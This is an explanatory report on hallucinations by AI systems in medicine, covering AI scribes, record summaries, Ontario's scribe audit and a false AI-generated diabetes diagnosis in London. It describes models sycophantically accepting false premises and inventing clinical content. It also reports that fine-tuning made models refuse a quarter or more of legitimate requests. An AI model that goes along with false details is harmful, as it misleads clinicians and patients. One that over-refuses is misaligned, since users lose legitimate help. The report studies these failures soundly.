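A model could accept neurostatin, a made-up test, simply because laboratories introduce new tests all the time and it has no complete list of them. Benchmarks reward guessing, which could then lead the model to treat the test as real instead of expressing uncertainty.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, ruled out that explanation by using facts the models already had. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). The researchers' earlier work had shown that the five models in the study could match such names almost perfectly.

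The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare, and asked each model for a persuasive letter warning people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so a model that used the information it had would refuse. The researchers then repeated the request with two hints, one giving the model permission to refuse and the other telling it to first recall how the two names were related.

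| Model | Refusals out of 50, plain request | Refusals out of 50, both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | at least 33 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o could identify the names as referring to one drug, but they did not use that fact until the prompt told them to. With only permission to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 times and GPT-4o 31 times. With both hints, the two models refused in all 47 cases and explained that the names referred to the same drug. Llama3-8B, the smallest of the Llama models, mostly refused without giving the reason.

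The second hint is of little use in practice, because whoever writes it must already know which fact the request gets wrong. A patient who knew that Tylenol was acetaminophen would not ask which was safer. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the method cannot scale to the full range of mistaken requests.

They therefore tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 300 requests of the same kind, each paired with a good refusal that a GPT model had written when given both hints. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, without any hints, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. Refusals also improved for pairs of names for singers, writers and places. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed, and the researchers said training the Llama model cost under $10.

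But the training also led the models to refuse some legitimate requests. The researchers wrote 20 requests that a model should fulfil, ten of them based on real drug safety recalls. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious fault in a hospital tool. About a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's refusals on the cancer drugs also lacked the correct reason. The models may have learned partly to refuse letters of this type, and only partly to check the names.

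### Why models go along with the user

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* connects it to the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers human raters prefer. Treating the user as right is an easy way to seem helpful. Sycophancy can affect even arithmetic, since models do much worse at simple sums after a user states that 1 + 1 = 956446.

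*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task. They concluded that it probably comes from how developers train these models rather than from a quirk of one product.

Such training could produce the neurostatin answer. A rater might compare two replies to the case of the confused woman. The first contains an interpretation of every result and a plan. The second contains a note that neurostatin is unfamiliar and a request for the doctor to check the name. A rater who doesn't know that the test is fictitious will probably prefer the first reply, and training will then make similar replies more likely. Raters with medical training would catch some of these inventions, but they would need time to look up every unfamiliar term.

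Pre-training probably has the same effect. In textbooks and journals, a detailed case is usually followed by a detailed discussion, and the author almost never remarks that one of the tests does not exist. A prompt full of specific results therefore makes the model more likely to give a specific answer than to question the results.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments with planted details tested finished models, and nobody retrained the same model with different raters to see whether it then challenged false details more often. However, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that training on examples of refusal can change the behaviour quickly.

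### Tests of newer models

A newer model is not necessarily less likely to accept false details. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the planted-detail test on GPT-5. It repeated or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

That drop is much larger than the average one in the original experiment. With the caution, GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the inventions as suspect, or at least avoid endorsing them, so the 65% reflects what it does by default. A hospital could add such a caution to every prompt automatically, but it would still need to test the caution on accurate cases, for the same reason as in the first experiment.

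Arena, a site that compares AI models, has published results for a wider range of systems on BullshitBench v2. The benchmark consists of 100 nonsensical questions about medicine, finance, law, software and physics that use real terminology. A model passes only if it clearly identifies a question as incoherent and declines to engage with it. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, pass rates ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%.

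Three models graded the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of them, so some of its lead could come from favoring its own style. The graders agreed on the outcome only about 80% of the time. But grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between leading developers' models. Arena concludes that developers can train models to spot nonsense, and Chen and colleagues' results support this.

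Letting a model reason more did not reliably improve detection, and in several model families it made detection worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than question the premise. Results differed between developers, and newer models have come out since these tests, so a buyer would have to test the particular model on offer.

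### How artificial the planted errors are

Serum neurostatin is a made-up test, so no laboratory will report a patient's result for it. One can fairly object that these experiments measure how models respond to tricks, which doctors don't play on their own software.

Some later tests are closer to ordinary work. Another Mount Sinai team, again including Omar, took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one false recommendation into each. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The team tested nine models with more than a million prompts, and the models frequently repeated such advice when it appeared in professional-sounding notes.

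A user can also introduce a false premise by forgetting to attach an image, as might happen in a clinic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions that depended on images but left the images out. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

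Mistakes in real records usually look different from the planted ones. Hospital software lets staff copy an old note into a new one, so a diagnosis that a doctor ruled out years ago can remain on the page. A clerk can attach a result to the wrong patient. These entries use real medical terms, so their wording doesn't reveal the error. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, a senior researcher on the discharge-summary study, calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Such a check might catch the cold milk advice, but it would not keep a "history of depression" that an earlier doctor entered by mistake out of a patient's summary. The experiments may be too easy in this respect, because an attentive reader could look up neurostatin and find no such test.

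The experiments also don't show how often false details occur, because the researchers put one into every case. Suppose models accept false details 66% of the time, the average in the first experiment. If one prompt in 50 contains a false detail that matters to the answer, about 1.3% of answers will be affected. If one in five does, about 13% will be. None of these studies measures how often real records contain such details, so their rates are not estimates of the risk to an ordinary patient.

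Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* that LLMs give detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases, but they cite this figure without its conditions. A reader could easily miss that it matches the result for the worst of six models from 2025 or earlier, tested without a caution.

Their own review covered 11 studies, of which only two counted hallucinations and none tested a model in clinical use. In one of the two, clinicians rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 Reddit posts from people seeking advice about dementia care. They found no fabricated answers, even though the model was already old. But with a sample of only 60, the true rate could still be around 5%, and these were general questions about care, with no patient record that might contain a wrong entry.

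## False entries in patients' notes: a London patient and Ontario's test of 20 AI scribes

In one London case, software put false diagnoses into a patient's record. An otherwise healthy man in his mid-twenties went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, a new entry appeared in his record at his GP practice. It left out the tonsillitis and falsely listed chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes late the previous year, and medications with doses.

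The entry was labelled as a summary "generated by Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health that processes documents arriving at a GP practice. The entry gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, with an invented postcode.

The man then received a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes. He worried briefly, then decided it was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about his diabetes. He said he didn't have it, and they looked through his notes together and found the AI-generated summaries. He later requested his full record and traced the diagnosis to Annie's entry. Nolan (2025) reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* for Fortune, which reviewed the records.

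The address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter. Annie may have received a blank or unreadable scan and generated a typical hospital letter instead. Or a sample document may have ended up in the man's file, and Annie summarised it correctly. Both are guesses, because nobody has published the document Annie processed.

### Two explanations, and one silence

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that this was a "one-off case of human error". A medical summariser, an employee who condenses incoming documents for patients' records, had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble added that Anima's software only suggests a summary and codes, and that a person must review every document before filing it.

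Anima Health, the vendor, did not answer Nolan's questions, so it has given no public explanation of why Annie produced the false summary. Noble explained only how the summary got into the record. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

By Noble's account the reviewer did spot the error, so this is not a case of automation bias.

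From there, a false entry can reach the patient in three steps:

1. The software drafts a summary and suggests codes. A code is a standard label for a diagnosis that other programs can search for.
2. A member of staff saves the draft, which makes it part of the patient's record.
3. A screening service looks for patients with a diabetes code and sends them invitations.

Nobody has to read the summary at the third step. Its absurd address would have alerted almost any reader, but a diabetes code doesn't include an address. Nolan presumes that the false entry led to the invitation, which fits the order of events, though no one has publicly traced the link.

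### How a scribe turns speech into a note

Annie works from documents, but an AI scribe works from sound, which adds a step that can fail. Speech recognition first turns the conversation into a transcript, which an LLM then rewrites as a clinical note, often under headings such as history, examination and plan. According to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, the software may miss details or confuse the speakers while transcribing, and it may introduce errors into the note even when the transcript is accurate. The article also mentions a small 2024 study in which all four transcription programs were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

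Besides mishearing words, speech recognition can produce sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, on 13,140 short recordings from interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in spring 2023. They looked for passages that differed between the runs and made the transcript longer than the real speech, then checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both times, Whisper transcribed this roughly but added an instruction, about softened butter in the first run and egg wash in the second. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such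 as violence, a made-up illness or a false link to a website.

Whisper generates a transcript token by token, using both the sound and the words it has already written. When nobody is speaking, the sound contains little information about what to write next, but Whisper may continue the text anyway. That would explain why pauses make invented text more likely. Recordings of people with aphasia were 41% non-speech on average, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of them. For the other speakers, the figures were 15% and 1.2%. Medical consultations have silences too, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

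These results are now mainly of historical interest. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Speech-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced none on the same recordings. That comparison favours them, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed. None of the recordings was a medical consultation.

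A later version, Whisper large-v3, still has this weakness. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which it produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of about 87% on a different set of such recordings and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals. Real consultations consist mostly of speech, so neither rate applies to them.

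Errors in writing the note are easiest to see when a scribe works from a transcript instead of audio. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two scribes received audio. The third received written transcripts, so its errors could not come from mishearing, yet 21% of its notes contained at least one error that survived a strict check. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately decided against it, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

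### What Ontario's evaluators found

Ontario tested complete products, so its results combine both kinds of failure. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, wanted a list of approved scribes that doctors and other health professionals could buy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals then assessed how accurately and completely the notes summarised the conversations.

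Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, later reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved products. All 20 had produced at least one kind of inaccuracy, according to her report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

| Fault in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
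| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Spence classes only the first row as hallucination. The wrong drugs are also hallucinations by the definition used here, because they contradict what the doctor said. The missing mental-health details, the most common fault, are omissions.

### Why a blood test is a likely invention

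The fabricated content included orders for blood tests and a referral for therapy that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes contained the phrase "no masses found" or described the patient as having anxiety, though nobody had discussed either subject.

Spence does not explain these inventions, but all of them are things that doctors often write. A model trained on many clinical notes will assign a high probability to a blood test under the heading "plan", just as it does to "depression" after "amitriptyline". If the template has a heading for the examination and the doctor didn't mention one, a stock phrase such as "no masses found" may be a more likely continuation than a blank space.

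Fox and colleagues found the same tendency in other products. Two scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, when it still had to be arranged with reception. In another case, a doctor asked a patient whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given in the current consultation. Each note describes what usually happens in such a consultation. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody has changed how often blood tests appear in the training data and measured the effect.

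Invented entries about routine care are also hard to notice. A doctor who orders blood tests for several patients in a morning may not remember that this patient wasn't among them. An unneeded test does limited harm, but a false "No masses found" is more serious because the next doctor may believe that a colleague examined the patient and may put off repeating the examination.

### Why two conversations cannot give an error rate

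It would be easy to read nine products out of 20 as a 45% chance that a scribe will make something up. But the figure counts products that fabricated something at least once in two notes. If a product does this in a share r of consultations, and its two results are independent, the probability of catching it in a two-note test is

1 − (1 − r)²

A product that fabricates something in a quarter of consultations has about a 44% chance of being caught when two of its notes are checked. One that does so in half of them still has a one in four chance of producing two clean notes. If all 20 products fabricated something in a quarter of consultations, evaluators would expect to catch about nine. They would also catch nine if nine products fabricated something every time and the other eleven never did. The test can't distinguish between these situations, though the difference would matter to a buyer.

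The results are not fully independent either, because every product received the same recordings. If an actor mumbled the name of a drug, many products could get it wrong, and the twelve wrong drugs might all come from that one moment. The mix of easy and difficult material also depended on what the two conversations happened to contain.

The vendors generated the notes offline, with no evaluator watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. Spence points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the output. She does not report that any vendor did this, but if any did, their products would perform worse in a clinic than in the test.

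Even a much larger test gives only a rough error rate. In Fox and colleagues' 565 notes, the share with at least one verified error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4%, depending on the group of consultations. The reviewers' instructions made an even bigger difference. On a sample of 115 notes, a strict panel of AI reviewers found errors in 28%, while one of the same AI models found them in 97% when told to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. Fox and colleagues don't regard either figure as the true rate.

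In Ontario's test, every approved product made at least one error across two conversations, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a different vendor from the list.

### How little accuracy counted

These errors had little influence on which products won approval. Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points, with 20 (4%) for the accuracy of the notes and up to 159 (30%) for the vendor's presence in Ontario, which included local partnerships and the location of its headquarters.

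A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion, so it could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The approved vendors averaged 405 points overall and 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so a vendor with average scores would have passed without its accuracy points.

Spence recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario refused, arguing that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements together gave accuracy enough weight. Vendors had to meet the mandatory requirements before scoring began, including the ability to generate comprehensive notes, but they only attested that they did. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations.

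Live demonstrations are practical. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), vendor testing included them in Canada's national programme, which offers funded scribe licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians.

### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed Spence's conclusions. He told reporters that the hallucinations arose during testing and were "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The radio station CJME reported that he also said medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision.

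Crawford is right that the simulated recordings harmed no patient, and Spence does not claim that they did. But a procurement test is meant to predict how products will perform in use. Supply Ontario had approved all 20 products despite the errors, and its purchasing arrangement had been in place since April 2025. Some vendors may have improved their software since the test, but neither Crawford nor Spence can know without a second test.

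His point about review is stronger. A doctor who took part in the consultation can remember what happened, an advantage that the summariser in London didn't have. OntarioMD, which supports the province's doctors, tells them in its guidelines to check the notes, but the approved products didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had. Spence recommended adding that step, and Supply Ontario agreed to examine whether it was feasible. Confirmation would show only that someone had clicked a button, so separate evidence is needed on how well people catch errors when they do read the notes.

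### Healthwatch England's warning

Spence cited the United Kingdom as an example of better practice. NHS guidance from April 2025 directed hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes registered with the MHRA as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. But Annie is also a Class I device, and registration did not prevent the false diabetes diagnosis. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) notes that the first 19 suppliers on NHS England's scribe registry, published in January 2026, had self-certified that they met the core requirements. The English system is similar in this way to the first stage of Ontario's.

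Scribes are already common in Britain. About 40% of GPs report having used them, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* puts the number of scribes in use across the NHS in England at 27 and describes several cases:

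- A test result read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left believing that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

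The Prozac instruction had no basis in the consultation, so it doesn't fit The Next Web's conclusion that no one in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact, only by real sentences that came out slightly wrong. That conclusion may fit the swapped drug. Dropping the word "null" also produced a false diagnosis, whatever caused the omission.

The article also reports that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices, which seems to conflict with the NHS guidance that Spence describes. The discrepancy may be partly because classification depends on the product. Under MHRA guidance from August 2026, a scribe may count as a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment.

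Healthwatch England had already published its research, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, in July 2026. Several patients had found errors that staff had missed. One of them, a healthcare professional, recognised a misdiagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Healthwatch England warned that if patients don't notice errors, these "may persist in their records". A patient without medical training would be less likely to question a diagnosis, and many patients never read their notes.

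The research included 44 stories from people who chose to respond to a survey, so it cannot show how often scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes. One vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. The study recorded only whether each note contained a hallucination, so a trivial addition counted as much as an invented diagnosis.

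## Summaries of hospital records: how often they are wrong

An AI scribe writes a note from one conversation, but hospitals also use LLMs to condense existing records, for example to turn a week of ward notes into a discharge summary, which tells a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and the method of counting. Three measurements, one by a software company and two at Stanford, illustrate how much the method affects the rate.

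### Doctors checking every sentence

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes. They used transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, so their notes are more like a scribe's notes than hospital summaries. They collected 450 notes over 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions for GPT-4.

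Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and looked for anything relevant that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 were hallucinated, and 84 of these (44%) were "major", meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. The published figures are 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations, which gives 40, 20 and 10 sentences. If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan. Ontario's scribes had also invented blood tests in that part of the note.

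The doctors also found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 (16.7%) were major. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although Asgari and colleagues report rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations. These rates can't be compared directly, because the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has many sentences, about 29 on average in this study. If each sentence has the same chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination in a 30-sentence note is

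1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. For major hallucinations alone it is about 18%.

The hallucinations were probably not independent of one another, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several sentences. A model that mistakes a muscle strain for a heart problem may put the mistake in the assessment and then add a heart test to the plan. The number of hallucinations also depended heavily on the instructions, and one experiment produced 54 in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. The 191 hallucinated sentences would have affected 42% of notes if each had been in a different note, but only 14% if every affected note had contained three. The totals fit either pattern, so 36% is a rough guide.

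### A model checking summaries against the record

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets staff put questions to an LLM about a patient's whole record, which may cover many years. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, took a 10% sample of its sessions between 9 September and 1 December 2025 and found 719 summaries in it. They had another model check these:

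1. A program cut each summary, and the record behind it, into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
2. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record that were closest in meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, decided whether those passages supported every clinically relevant fact in the piece.
4. A second prompt sorted the unsupported claims. A claim with no basis in the record counted as a hallucination, and one that contradicted the record counted as an inaccuracy.

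The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. This report counts both as hallucinations, the first extrinsic and the second intrinsic, for a total of 2.33 per summary. A sample from the July pilot averaged almost the same, 2.49. When staff reviewed the pilot's errors by hand, most concerned the order of events, laboratory values and other numbers, or who had done what. ChatEHR's standing instructions already prohibited the model from making up information or going beyond the patient's notes.

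If the sample is typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,100 summaries in those twelve weeks, with some 16,500 unsupported claims. But the count of unsupported claims depends on the judge. If the search in the second step misses a passage, the judge could label a true claim unsupported. The judge was also instructed to reject anything that a reader could infer only with outside medical knowledge, which would include some harmless inferences. It may also have accepted false claims. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with its verdicts on claims. They also had it grade each summary's potential for harm, but they do not publish the grades.

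Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. If errors fell at random with an average of 2.33 per summary, only about 32% of summaries would have so few, so the errors must cluster in some summaries. This clustering is another reason to distrust the 36% figure for notes. It also means that an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary doesn't imply that 73% of summaries contain one.

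### Doctors reporting what they noticed

Stanford's second measurement relied on the doctors who used a tool called MedAgentBrief. The tool drafted summaries for patients on a 24-bed hospital unit every night from 1 August to 11 October 2025. The unit's 11 doctors received the drafts by email in the morning and could use, edit or ignore them. They used the AI's text for 219 of 384 discharges.

The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. Inaccuracies also count as hallucinations under this report's definition, so between 20 and 22 of the summaries contained at least one.

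The 100 summaries were not a random sample. They included 88 of the 219 summaries that doctors used, but only 12 of the 165 that they didn't. If doctors tended to ignore poor summaries, the true error rates were higher. With only two cases in 100, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

The doctors also rated the harm each summary could do if it went out unedited. They saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries, potential for mild harm in 11 (unlikely in nine of them) and likely moderate harm in one. Stanford University puts the mild group at 21, but the ratings would then add up to 110 instead of 100. The summary rated as likely to cause moderate harm reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral drug was to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition.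 Two independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk.

Doctors thought that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the hospital's computer logs showed a much smaller saving. Of the seven doctors with earlier data, five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes, and two became slower. The overall change was not statistically significant. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, although TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* notes that two of ten doctors reported more burnout. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool caused the improvement. The researchers suspect that revising a draft feels easier than starting from nothing.

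This should make hospitals cautious about savings claimed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's chat function at about $2.2 million a year, but they assumed that each query saves ten minutes and did not measure the time saved.

### Why the three rates cannot be ranked

| | Asgari and colleagues | ChatEHR | MedAgentBrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summarised | Mock primary-care consultations | Whole patient records | Notes from one hospital stay |
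| Who checked | Two doctors per note | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The doctors using the drafts |
| Unit | Share of sentences | Average per summary | Share of summaries |
| Hallucinations | 1.47% | 0.73, plus 1.60 inaccuracies | 2%, plus 20% with inaccuracies |
| Omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Not counted | 25% |

Suppose a 30-sentence summary gives a patient's potassium as 5.0 when the record has 3.5, and everything else is right. Its error rate is 3.3% if measured as the share of sentences with an error. The ChatEHR method would count one inaccuracy and no hallucinations. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, the whole summary would count as inaccurate if the doctor noticed the error and filled in the form, and as accurate if the doctor missed it.

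Stanford's two results therefore don't show that MedAgentBrief was the more accurate tool. A machine judge that examines every passage will flag trivial problems that no doctor would report. A busy doctor will miss some real errors, though one who has treated the patient may also catch a false statement that the notes seem to support. Ranking the tools would require testing them on the same patients' records, with the same judges following the same instructions.

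### Compared with what doctors write

Hospital summaries were unreliable long before LLMs. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research in which ordinary discharge reports were often late or incomplete. The useful comparison is therefore between an LLM and the doctor who would otherwise write the summary.

The fairest such comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers chose 100 hospital stays at random and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the notes from each. Doctors then checked the AI's summary and the original physician's summary against all the notes, without knowing which was which.

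| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The difference in hallucinations is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also have been true, because a doctor can remember something that nobody wrote down. GPT-4 Turbo clearly did worse on omissions. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both kinds of summary, but the AI's summaries had more errors and a higher overall harm score, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 7. Both scores are very low, and the reviewers liked the two kinds of summary about equally.

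An older study of emergency departments had similar results. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a small Llama 2 model to write the note that accompanies a patient from the emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians rated 50 of the model's notes and 50 written by physicians. The model's notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for safety, and the physicians' notes averaged 4.50. Hallucinations contributed little to the difference, since none was rated worse than a mild risk. But in 13 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes, a reviewer thought missing information could create a risk at the second most serious level, and in 11, a reviewer thought the same of faulty reasoning. The physicians' notes received no such ratings for either fault.

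Automatic scoring had put the model well ahead of the physicians. The model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' notes 0.088 on a measure of how many word pairs a note shares with a reference note. The researchers had improved the reference notes by hand and trained the model on others like them, so the model used similar wording.

More recent results show a smaller gap between AI and physicians. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers found GPT-4o's summaries just as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the AI's version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. They noted no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full patient records, so they could have caught only implausible ones and would have missed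 an error like the pneumonia patient's invented depression.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) got a different result for completeness. Junior doctors in New York had three minutes to improve each summary, whether an LLM or a physician had written it. Senior doctors then judged the edited AI versions more complete. However, they judged the physicians' versions freer of invented or wrong statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI versions freer of them in 19, though most of the differences were slight.

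Length may explain why the AI's summaries were less complete than the physicians' in San Francisco and Groningen but more complete in New York. In Groningen, the AI's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, and in San Francisco, reviewers found the AI's summaries more concise. In New York, the AI's drafts averaged 282 words and the physicians' 226. A hospital that asks for short summaries is likely to get more omissions, whichever model it uses.

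Asgari and colleagues claim that their best instructions brought major errors below the published human rate of one error and four omissions per note. But that rate counts errors of every kind, not just major ones. When minor omissions are included, one of their two best sets of instructions still left 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. They also had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, and these had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the LLM's notes, much as in San Francisco.

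Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may well do better. Still, the results suggest that people also introduce false statements into medical records.

### Whether omissions are the larger problem

In San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries written by an AI tool built into their record system. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had read.

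Kahl and colleagues argue that omissions may be the larger threat and are harder to detect. A doctor who doubts a statement can look it up, but to find what is missing she has to read the record, which the summary was meant to spare her. Some of the omissions in San Diego occurred because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens. One physician complained that this limited a summary to two notes. Current models can process far more.

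The most serious errors in the San Francisco study support the argument. Reviewers rated 11 errors as having the potential for permanent harm or worse. Ten of them were omissions, five by GPT-4 Turbo and five by physicians.

However, every summary has to leave things out, and readers disagree about what belongs in it. Doctors in the MedAgentBrief study reported omissions even when the summary mentioned a detail but gave it too little emphasis, according to the study's researchers, quoted in TechTarget. False statements are also more likely than omissions to be serious. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

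A wrong detail can also be harder to notice than a missing one. One of the San Diego summaries described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. A doctor who reads "moderate" has less reason to check the valve's condition before an operation than one who sees no mention of it.

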